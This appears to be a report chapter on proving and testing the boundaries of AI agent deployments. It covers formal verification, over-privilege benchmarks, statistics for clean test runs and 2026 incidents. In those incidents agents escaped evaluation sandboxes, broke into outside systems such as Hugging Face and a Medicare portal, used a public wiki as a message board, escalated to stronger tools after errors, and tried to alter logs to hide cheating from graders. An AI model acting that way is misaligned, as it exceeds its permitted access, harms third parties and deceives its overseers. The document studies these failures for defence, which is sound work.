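The test covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. There were four runs in all, some of which let the property-writing step see the code for comparison. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Those times exclude writing the proofs, which used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. The result shows that the method works on a very small framework. Moon and Varshney leave larger ones, such as LangChain, to future work.

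Dafny's compiler turns the verified source into the Python program that runs. The guarantee does not cover the ordinary version of PocketFlow. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The wording of the policy also matters. The theorem's condition on files is that each path "starts with" the workspace folder. If this only compares text, a path in `/reports-old` would satisfy the condition because it starts with `/reports`, and the verifier would not flag that it is in a different folder.

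### A safety condition that constrained nothing

Moon and Varshney found a more serious gap in one of their own specifications. The document workflow keeps a list, `docs_read`, of what the agent has read, and checks each document against another list, `allowed_docs`. The template for safety properties had neither list. Its closest equivalents were `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

When the model could not see the code, it treated each document as if it were a tool call and required it to be on the list of allowed tools. The names were misleading, but the condition did limit which documents the agent could read. When the model could see the code, it noticed that the lists did not match and left `tool_calls` empty throughout. The safety condition was still

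for every c in `tool_calls`, c is in `allowed_tools`

With `tool_calls` empty, no c can break this condition, so it is vacuously true of every run. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks even though it put no limit on which documents the agent could read.

The second check was meant to catch vacuous specifications, but it missed this one because it tests the proof's bookkeeping, such as whether the step counter agrees with the history, and the bookkeeping was sound. None of the checks tests each safety condition separately. Moon and Varshney say the pipeline needs another check to confirm that every condition has something to apply to in at least one reachable state. A human reviewer can apply the same test by asking for a run in which the list is not empty.

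Four runs are too few to tell how often this happens. Keeping the code from the model helped here only because the model found a way to express the rule in borrowed terms. In *MAGS* (2026), people instead review the safety requirements for each domain once and freeze them before a model writes any code. Freezing stops the model from weakening a requirement to make a proof succeed, but it also keeps any empty requirement the reviewers miss.

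### Effects outside the interface

The theorem covers only modelled events, so to apply it to a deployment, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. If the agent can open a network connection directly from Python, as in the script that bypasses `send_mail`, the theorem doesn't cover that connection.

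A general shell causes a different problem. If an operator adds "run a shell command" to the list of allowed tools, the proof still succeeds. It shows that the agent calls only allowed tools, but one of them can now run any command. Moon and Varshney accept that the guarantee is then only as strong as whatever restricts the shell. For a coding agent, that is usually the sandbox.

The list of events, like the mapping α in the inclusion condition, must also include indirect effects, such as the mirror's own connections to the internet.

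### Checking agent skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs to do a certain kind of task. A manifest can declare the capabilities that the skill uses, such as network access or reading files. (These are kinds of operation, unlike the unforgeable references in seL4.) Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes three methods for showing that a skill stays within its manifest:

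1. **Static analysis of the scripts.** An analyser reads each script without running it and works out the largest set of effects it could have. If a script builds and runs new code, the analyser assumes that it could do anything.
2. **A typed interface for tool calls.** The function that carries out tool calls accepts only calls whose capability is in the manifest. This covers the model, which the first method cannot analyse.
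3. **A bounded search.** A solver looks for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, that changes something without leaving an approved entry in the audit log. A check at runtime is meant to cover longer sequences.

The skill ships with the results, and the agent's software repeats all three analyses before loading it, so the software doesn't have to rely on whoever produced the results.

The evidence is 53 passing unit tests and one worked example. In the example, a skill for summarising web pages had declared network access and file reading, and the first method reported that the skill also wrote to a cache folder. Catching such mistakes is useful, but Metere did not run the methods on a collection of skills, so nobody knows how often they find real problems or reject harmless skills.

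The released software is also weaker than the methods in the theorems. It scans scripts for text patterns instead of using a full program analyser, so it can miss an effect written in a way nobody anticipated. For the third method, it lists sequences one by one. With three capabilities there are four possibilities per call, so the example's limit of 100 calls allows 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. That is too many to list, though a solver may be able to handle that limit.

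The main theorem has a gap too. Metere's definition of containment requires every request, even a refused one, to be for a declared capability. A model can request anything, so it can violate this condition even when the interface refuses the request. The argument supports the weaker claim that no undeclared capability is used successfully. That may be all an operator needs, but Metere's proofs are prose sketches, and a proof checker would probably have caught this kind of mistake.

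The definition also compares only kinds of capability, not their arguments, so messages to Bob and to Dana would both count as "send mail". *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) makes a more limited claim for a similar tool, SkillFortify. The tool's first version guarantees only what static analysis can establish about a skill's code, and it relies on a sandbox to handle operations that the code constructs as it runs.

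### A proof about information flow

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves an information-flow property for a small language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, as in Fides. The language also has commands for sending text to a model, starting a separate conversation, and running code that the model writes.

The property is a form of noninterference, which means that data an observer is not allowed to see has no effect on what the observer does see. With an ordinary program, one can change the secret data, run the program again and compare the visible results. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so one has to compare the probabilities of the visible results instead. Whether a program finishes can also depend on the secret data.

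Suppose an agent writes to an outsider after reading whether a company made a profit:

| What the agent read | "Hello" | "Good morning" | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Garby and colleagues call two such rows compatible if the larger of the two probabilities for each message, added up over all messages, comes to at most 1. Here the larger values are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so the rows are compatible. If the second row were 0.7 and 0.3, the larger values would add up to 1.1, and the program would violate the property.

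Compatible rows can differ, but Garby and colleagues prove that the difference is at most the average probability that the program doesn't finish, which is 0.1 in the table. If the program always finishes, the rows must be identical.

Garby and colleagues proved a theorem in Lean that covers every program in their language, including agents that write and run their own code. The interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model is part of the same Lean development. Cedar instead relies on tests to check that its Rust implementation matches its Lean model. Garby and colleagues' detailed approach seems worthwhile, because they also found information flows that CaMeL's tracking misses.

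Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, so the language has an `endorse` command that marks such data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot leak secrets, whatever an attacker puts in it. Endorsement can still let an attacker influence the agent's actions.

This happened in tests of Randori, an agent written in the language and run with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the labels blocked this attack.

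The total makes the labels look better tested than they were. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attack needed an operation that would not appear in the agent's plan anyway, so only 423 runs tested more than the planning. Without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 tasks, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies switched on. Part of that difference may come from looser rules, since Randori uses only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data.

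The theorems assume that the developer has labelled data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. The tests simulated the tools inside the language. A real mail service would be outside it, so the proof would not cover what that service did with a message.

### How universal the guarantee is

Moon and Varshney call the guarantee from containment verification universal. In their comparison of safety methods, sandboxes get the weakest grade, "empirical", because nobody has proved that they work. That is fair for Docker and Firecracker, which they name, but kernel-level isolation can also have a machine-checked proof, as seL4 does.

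"Universal" refers to all sequences of actions at the interface. For a deployed agent, the trusted base still includes the written policy, the relations that connect the two transition systems, the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. Effect exclusivity adds anything that could let an effect bypass the interface, such as the Python runtime and the operating system. Moon and Varshney acknowledge these limits and recommend also using a sandbox.

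Supporters of machine-checked proofs answer the objection that much remains unproved by saying that the unproved part does not grow with the model's capability. Methods that rely on a model's good behaviour may become harder to trust as models improve. But whether a running program matches its specification depends on ordinary code, which people can inspect and repair, and a better model does not change that.

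This is correct about the theorem, and it is a real advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployment is equally safe with every model. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. A more capable agent may be more likely to find a flaw of that kind in the trusted base, even though it doesn't add any.

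## Testing a boundary and reading a clean result

A test uses the deployed system itself, unlike a proof or an analysis of settings, so it can catch faults that a model of the system leaves out, such as an old firewall rule or a service that does more than anyone expected. But it covers only the attempts the tester makes.

### How a boundary test works

To test the example deployment, an operator can run a small program inside the agent's sandbox, with the agent's credentials and network access. This is better than asking the agent to try, because the agent may decline or give up, and then the attempt never reaches the controls. The program works through a list of attempts with known correct results:

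| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Read a file in `/reports` | Succeeds |
| Read a dummy file outside `/reports` | Fails |
| Fetch a package that the mirror has stored | Succeeds |
| Connect to a test server on the internet | Fails |
| Send mail to Dana | Succeeds |
| Send mail to a test mailbox | Fails |

The test includes permitted attempts because a broken test can look like a strong boundary. If the sandbox's network is down, every forbidden connection fails. A message that reaches Dana shows that the network and the mail service were working when the other message failed.

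The operator also has to look for the effect where it would occur. An error message in the sandbox doesn't prove that the mail service sent nothing, so the operator checks the test mailbox too. Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks separately count blocked requests, violations that went through, and permitted plans that the controls rejected.

The operator can also check that the test works by deliberately removing a control in a copy of the deployment that has no real data. For example, the operator takes the recipient limit off the mail token and runs the list again. The message to the test mailbox should now arrive, and the test should report it. If the message arrives and the test reports nothing, the test would also have missed a real fault. If the message doesn't arrive, another control may have stopped it, and the operator has to remove that one too before learning whether the test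 works.

This doesn't show that the recipient limit is unnecessary, because the limit might stop an attempt that isn't on the list. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute the claim that a security measure is necessary.

The operator should repeat the whole test after every change to the rules, tokens or services, since the results describe only the system that was running at the time. Zhou and Zhang also suggest introducing changes during a test, such as withdrawing a permission while a request is waiting or having two agents act at once. Testing two purchasing agents at once could reveal that both can make a purchase under a shared limit of one.

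### Segmentation tests under the payment-card rules

Many companies that handle card payments separate the network that holds card data from their other networks, a practice called segmentation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires these companies to test that boundary with penetration tests, in which a person tries to get through the defences as an attacker would.

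The current version is 4.0.1. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited comments on it from 3 June to 20 July 2026, as the first step towards a successor.

Requirement 11.4.5 calls for a segmentation test at least once every 12 months and after any change to the segmentation controls. The test must cover every control in use and confirm that the card network is isolated from all systems outside the standard's scope. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers. Their networks tend to be larger and change more often, and a break-in at one provider can expose many of its customers.

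The tester can be an employee or an outside firm, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. In practice, this should rule out the people who manage the firewall. The tester does not need one of the council's own assessor qualifications.

After repairing a weakness, companies must repeat the test. They must keep the results and records of any repairs for at least 12 months. An assessor later examines the segmentation controls, the written test method and the latest results, and interviews staff about the tester's qualifications and independence.

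According to the council's guidance, nobody can classify a penetration test as a "pass" or a "fail", and a test that finds nothing typically reflects badly on the tester. This seems too harsh for segmentation tests, since a working boundary should produce a clean result. But the strength of that evidence depends on what the tester tried, so an operator should keep the full list of attempts as well as the verdict.

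Segmentation tests mostly check whether someone can get into a protected network. An operator who adapts these rules for agents would need to focus more on what can get out of a sandbox. A 12-month interval is also too long for a deployment that gains new tools every few weeks, so the rule about testing after changes matters more.

The council notes that testers often reach other servers through one they have already accessed. A comparable test of the report-writing agent would try to reach other systems through the mirror and the mail service, because testing the sandbox's own connections shows only what the agent can reach directly.

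### Testing for permissions an agent does not need

A deployment can pass every boundary test and still have a policy that is wider than the work requires. Successful runs don't reveal this. Suppose two copies of the example deployment differ only in their mail tokens. One token permits mail only to Dana, and the other permits mail to anyone. If the agent sends Dana a report, both runs succeed and leave the same log. More runs like these wouldn't reveal the difference, because they never use the second token's extra permission.

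A better approach is to remove something and check whether the task still works. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agent skills. One real skill was supposed to record a user's work sessions and chart them. It also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect information about the user's computer.

Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report is fine if the user asked for that. SkillScope therefore tests each suspicious action against particular requests:

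1. It maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions, and a language model picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each of these, a model writes user requests that should lead the agent to perform the action.
3. The agent carries out each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed.
4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still worked without it.

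For an action a and a request p, the definition of over-privilege is

OverPriv(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ [¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)]

Sensitive(a) means the action is of a kind that matters, such as running a command or sending data outside. Auth(a, p) means the request authorised the action. Unnec(a, p) means the run without the action still met the user's goal and kept the steps and side effects the request needed.

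Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. When a model wrote the requests from the skill's description instead of the graph, SkillScope found only 76. When a model judged necessity without running the skill, SkillScope found 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

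SkillScope flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces (9.6%) as over-privileged. People checked a sample of 300 flagged skills and estimated that about 94% of the flags were correct. The sample contained only flagged skills, so it can't be used to estimate how many over-privileged skills SkillScope missed.

SkillScope removes actions, so it can't detect a permission that the skill never uses. To test the mail token, an operator would have to narrow the token itself and run the agent's usual tasks. If the tasks all still work, they didn't need the wider token.

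**Choosing stronger tools than necessary.** Excess permissions matter more if agents tend to use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether they do. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools. Three of the tools have limited privileges and three have more, but any of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient.

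*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to change a staff record. The weaker tools use the normal personnel system, which validates changes and keeps an audit log. One of the stronger tools writes directly to the employee database, and another bypasses validation.

Yang and colleagues made the weaker tools return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns and could try again or switch to another weak tool. Six of the eleven models they tested used a stronger tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. None of these is among the newest models, so the individual rates may not hold for current agents.

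Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weak tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Fewer scenarios can have reached each later stage, so the model must have become more likely to escalate as errors mounted. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, also found over-privilege across model families under ordinary conditions, without an attacker.

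None of these choices broke a rule, because the agents had permission to use all six tools. The benchmark measures a model's preferences, and all eleven models could take the same actions. An operator who doesn't want an agent to write directly to the employee database should remove the tool that allows it, even if the model rarely chooses that tool.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose an operator runs an agent on 300 realistic tasks and finds no violations. If every run has the same chance p of a violation, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

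(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1% per run. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound per run | Expected violations in 1,000 further runs at that rate |
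|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.1 |

So after 300 clean runs, the next 1,000 could still include about 10 violations, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula gives 99% confidence instead of 95% and raises the bound to about 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that the operator would have noticed every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, and the same question applies to a test for violations. If the logs record only half of all violations, the bound doubles to about 2%.

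The bound also depends on the mix of tasks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups of patients. If only 30 of the 300 runs involved sending mail, the bound for runs that send mail is 9.5%.

### When the bound stops applying

**The agent searches for openings.** The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible requests to a service gets past its checks. If each of the 300 runs made one random request, there would be a 97% chance that none got through. An agent that tried all 10,000 would find the opening. The 1% bound is correct for random requests but doesn't predict whether a search will succeed.

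**Agents may share discoveries across runs.** They may have a common memory or leave files for each other, so one discovery can affect every later run. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of finding an opening. In 1,000 independent runs, the expected number of violations is 1. If every run after the discovery uses the same opening, the expected number is about 368. There is a 74% chance that the 300 test runs would all be clean and give no warning of this.

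**The model changes.** In ToolPrivBench, the rate ranged from under 10% to almost 65% across models with the same tasks and tools. A bound from one model's runs doesn't reliably apply to its replacement, so the operator has to restart the count from zero. Changing the prompt or the tools can also invalidate the bound.

A boundary test that uses a fixed program avoids the last problem, because no model takes part. But the rule of three doesn't help there either. A firewall that blocks a connection once will normally block an identical connection every time, so 300 repetitions tell you little more than one test. The test's value depends on how many different routes the list covers, and the list can't be a random sample of all possible routes because it leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

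The two outcomes of a boundary test are therefore very unequal as evidence. If a forbidden message reaches the test mailbox, a path exists, however many other messages were blocked. The operator only has to confirm that the test used the agent's real permissions. If the message doesn't arrive, that attempt failed under those conditions, and another might succeed. Herley makes the general point that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure.

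When the set of things to test is small and fixed, a tester can try all of them, and a clean result settles whether the boundary holds until someone changes the system. For example, if an agent can only choose from a list of twelve fixed actions, a tester can try all twelve. A tester can also try every port on one server from inside the sandbox. The set of programs that an agent could write and run in a shell is far too large to test this way.

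## What incidents and logs show

Agents also probe their boundaries during tasks that weren't designed to test those boundaries. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had acted outside the limits their operators intended. Most of these cases occurred in evaluations of hacking ability, in which developers switch off some of the safeguards that released models have.

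### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI ran its research agents in containers and controlled network access from outside them, so an agent could have a shell and a browser without internet access. Agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, the same arrangement as the mirror in the example deployment.

In July 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation reached the internet through this shared service and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the workloads had no direct internet access, but that blocking direct access was not enough when they could reach services with "transitive paths outside the intended environment".

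Signs had appeared for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the package service went down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were using the internet again the next day.

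Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

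It began with blunt measures, requiring a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected environment, at first denying all outbound network access, and later removing the package service from that environment. The August report then sets out longer-term changes. The right-hand column lists what someone verifying each change would still need to establish.

| Change | What it should prevent | What still needs checking |
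|---|---|---|
| High-risk workloads get no direct or transitive internet access, only a service that supplies stored copies | An agent's request causing a live connection to an outside host | That the service never fetches anything new for these workloads |
| Two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster of machines | A single wrong rule opening a path | That no one account, setting or fault can open both |
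| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | Code getting from the sandbox to its host | The virtual machine software and its settings |
| Controls on who can change network limits | A workload or compromised service giving itself a new path | Which accounts can still change the limits |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services | A service becoming a way around the other limits | That the list of services is complete |
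| Regular automated testing of security properties, using OpenAI's own models | A limit lapsing unnoticed after a change | Which routes the tests try |

The stored-copy service corresponds to a mirror that serves only what it already holds. But OpenAI may let other research workloads fetch live pages through the same service, case by case. The service therefore has to distinguish workloads that may fetch live pages from those that may not, and the mechanism that does this becomes part of the trusted base.

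How much a second network layer helps depends on whether the two layers fail independently. Suppose each has a gap 1% of the time. If the gaps are independent, both layers will have a gap at once only 0.01% of the time. If both layers take their rules from the same list of approved destinations, a mistake in the list creates a gap in both, and the overlap could be as high as 1%. Neither layer blocks traffic to a service that OpenAI has approved, so the work on supporting services matters at least as much.

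OpenAI argues that testing should be continuous because "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet". Several seemingly unrelated changes can break one over days or weeks. When the report came out, the automated testing tools were still in development, and OpenAI gave no test results for the new limits. In September, OpenAI reported the gap in its network filter that Ghosh mentions.

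### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

During certain hacking evaluations, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which had built the evaluations. Anthropic believed the evaluations ran without internet access and told the models so in its prompt.

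*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports incidents that the company had not noticed when they happened. Anthropic began looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 past runs and by the next day had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. The two organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything.

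In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a model went on to break into something. That rate doesn't measure how often isolation failed, because isolation was missing in every run on a connected machine, whatever the model did there. A boundary test could have detected this with one attempt to connect to a test server from inside such a machine. Anthropic says that checking all the internet paths before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

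The first review was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

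Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that the transcripts contain no other incidents as serious, though Claude could not catch anything the scan had filtered out.

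Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside vendors.

### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, the access limit was part of another organization's system. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, offers statistics through an online portal and keeps other data behind it non-public. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to some of the non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

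Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **18 June:** The agent gets into the portal. It was already the early morning of 19 June in eastern Australia.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
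- **11 September:** Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.

OpenAI had therefore known for about four weeks before it told the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it would now notify affected parties immediately, review its agents' testing back to November 2025, and add monitoring when it trains new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

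An operator usually can't inspect the permissions on someone else's website, and an agent with access to the open web can reach any faults those sites have. An operator who lists "public statistics portal" as a permitted destination is relying on the portal's owner to block access to everything else.

### Reachable and authorised actions at AISI

AISI tests advanced models for the UK government. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, partly so that they could download tools. The sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's other systems held. But according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

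The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the test, describes the simulated network as the "intended authorization boundary". No control stopped the agents from crossing that boundary to reach the internet. AISI had not told the agents about the boundary or given them specific instructions about how they could use their internet access.

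The policy permitted agents to attack the simulated network and download tools, but the controls let them contact almost any site on the internet. Because the controls allowed more than the policy permitted, the inclusion condition failed in all 122 runs before any agent acted. In 112 of the runs, the agents did not use the extra access, so those runs appear compliant.

A clear instruction might have helped, as it did in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but the same sites would still have been reachable. AISI similarly concludes that good containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries. It is building finer controls into its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Staff will also have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

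### What a log can establish

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reconstructed events from records of what their agents had done. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such records agent traces. They include instructions, tool calls and their results, memory operations, and messages between agents.

Let D be the set of actions that the agents performed, L the set that the log records, and R the set of reachable actions. Comparing the log with the policy can show that

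L ⊆ ⟦P⟧

meaning that every recorded action was permitted. If the log is complete and nobody has altered it, L equals D, so the agents stayed within the policy for as long as the log covers. This is worth knowing, for instance to a customer who wants to be sure that an agent didn't send their data anywhere last month.

A log doesn't establish that every action the agent can take is permitted (R ⊆ ⟦P⟧), which is the guarantee the operator wants for the future. It contains only actions that were performed, and the agent may be able to take others that it never has. A longer log adds more of the actions that agents tend to take, but it may never include the one that a different model, or the same model with a harder task, would try.

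**Completeness** depends on where the recording takes place. Suppose the report-writing agent uses a script to mail Bob, as in the earlier example:

| Log kept by | Entry for the message to Bob |
|---|---|
| Tool-call checker | None |
| Network proxy | A connection to the mail service, which the policy permits |
| Mail service | A message to Bob |

The violation appears only in the mail service's log. A connection that the mirror opens to an outside host appears in the mirror's log but nowhere in the sandbox. An operator therefore needs records from the systems where an agent's actions take effect.

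Comparing logs can also reveal actions that bypassed the checker. For example, each message might need its own connection to the mail service. If the proxy then recorded twelve connections but the checker recorded only eleven `send_mail` calls, one message was sent without going through the checker.

**Protection from alteration** matters because agents may have a reason to change the record. OpenAI found that models in its evaluations sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately relied on. An agent with administrator control of a service could do more damage to that service's own log, so the safest copy is one that the service can add to but not edit.

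A common way to make changes to a log detectable is to store each entry with a short digest computed from that entry and the previous digest. Changing an old entry then changes every digest after it. Someone outside the system has to hold a recent digest, because otherwise whoever controls the whole log could recompute the chain. The technique can't show that the software recorded every event.

Few agent systems seem to offer this kind of protection. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported traces that were tamper-evident or came with proof of which system produced them. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed others.

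Even a complete and unaltered log is useful only if someone finds the relevant entry. Anthropic had the January transcript for about seven months. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Models have to do most of the reading in a search that large, and Anthropic's first attempt shows that they can miss relevant entries.

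### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

One incident, like one successful attempt in a boundary test, is enough to show that a limit can fail. But it is weak evidence of how often limits fail elsewhere, because the public learns only of incidents that someone noticed and disclosed.

Noticing often took a long time and sometimes depended on luck:

| Case | First known action | When the operator knew | What led to the discovery |
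|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An internal alert and a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | A review of past runs |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | A review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about outgoing data |

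The discoveries are also connected. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past runs that it began because of Hugging Face, and Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI. The cluster of incidents in one summer may therefore partly reflect more searching. An operator may have reported no incidents because its boundaries are good or because it hasn't looked for any.

Disclosure is also selective, so the known cases are a lower bound. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers made the episode public. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI looked at the site, and inferred that employees had probably known. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after a Reuters story, and said that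 the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Two days after Fortune's article, Nolan (2026) reported that, according to researchers, OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites.

The true number of incidents is higher than the public count, but nobody knows what fraction of incidents operators notice or what fraction of those they disclose. If operators notice half of all incidents and disclose half of those, ten public incidents imply a total of about 40. If they notice only one in ten and still disclose half of those, the total is about 200. After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler rightly said that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

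AISI reported that 10 of 122 runs were affected, or about 8%. That figure depends on the mix of models, because nine of the affected runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none was among the 44 with other models. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In every run, the agent faced a difficult hacking task with some safeguards off, so we can infer little from these results about an agent that writes reports.

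The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. Such a rule would make disclosure less selective, but operators can report only what they have noticed. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

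## How industrial network segmentation is certified

Customers and insurers can rarely inspect an operator's network themselves. A certificate gives them the judgement of an independent organisation that has examined it. The most developed model for networks divided into separately protected parts is IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems of factories, power stations, waterworks and similar sites. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the series together.

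### Why factories and utilities divide their networks

A control system opens valves and runs motors, and it stops machines when something goes wrong, so an attack on it can injure people as well as expose data. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner* (2026), a guide for companies that want a site certified, names three losses that matter most. In a loss of protection, the automatic safety functions stop working. In a loss of control, the system can no longer keep the equipment running as it should. In a loss of view, operators can't see what the equipment is doing or adjust it.

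Individual industrial machines are often hard to secure. Equipment may stay in use long after its supplier stops supporting it, so known flaws go unrepaired. Even scanning the network for flaws has caused some components to fail. An owner who can't repair a device can still divide the network to limit which machines can contact it. This also limits how far an intruder can get from the first machine they take over.

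In IEC 62443, a zone is a group of assets that share security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. A zone can be physical, such as a locked control room, or logical, such as a set of machines behind a firewall.

### Planning the zones

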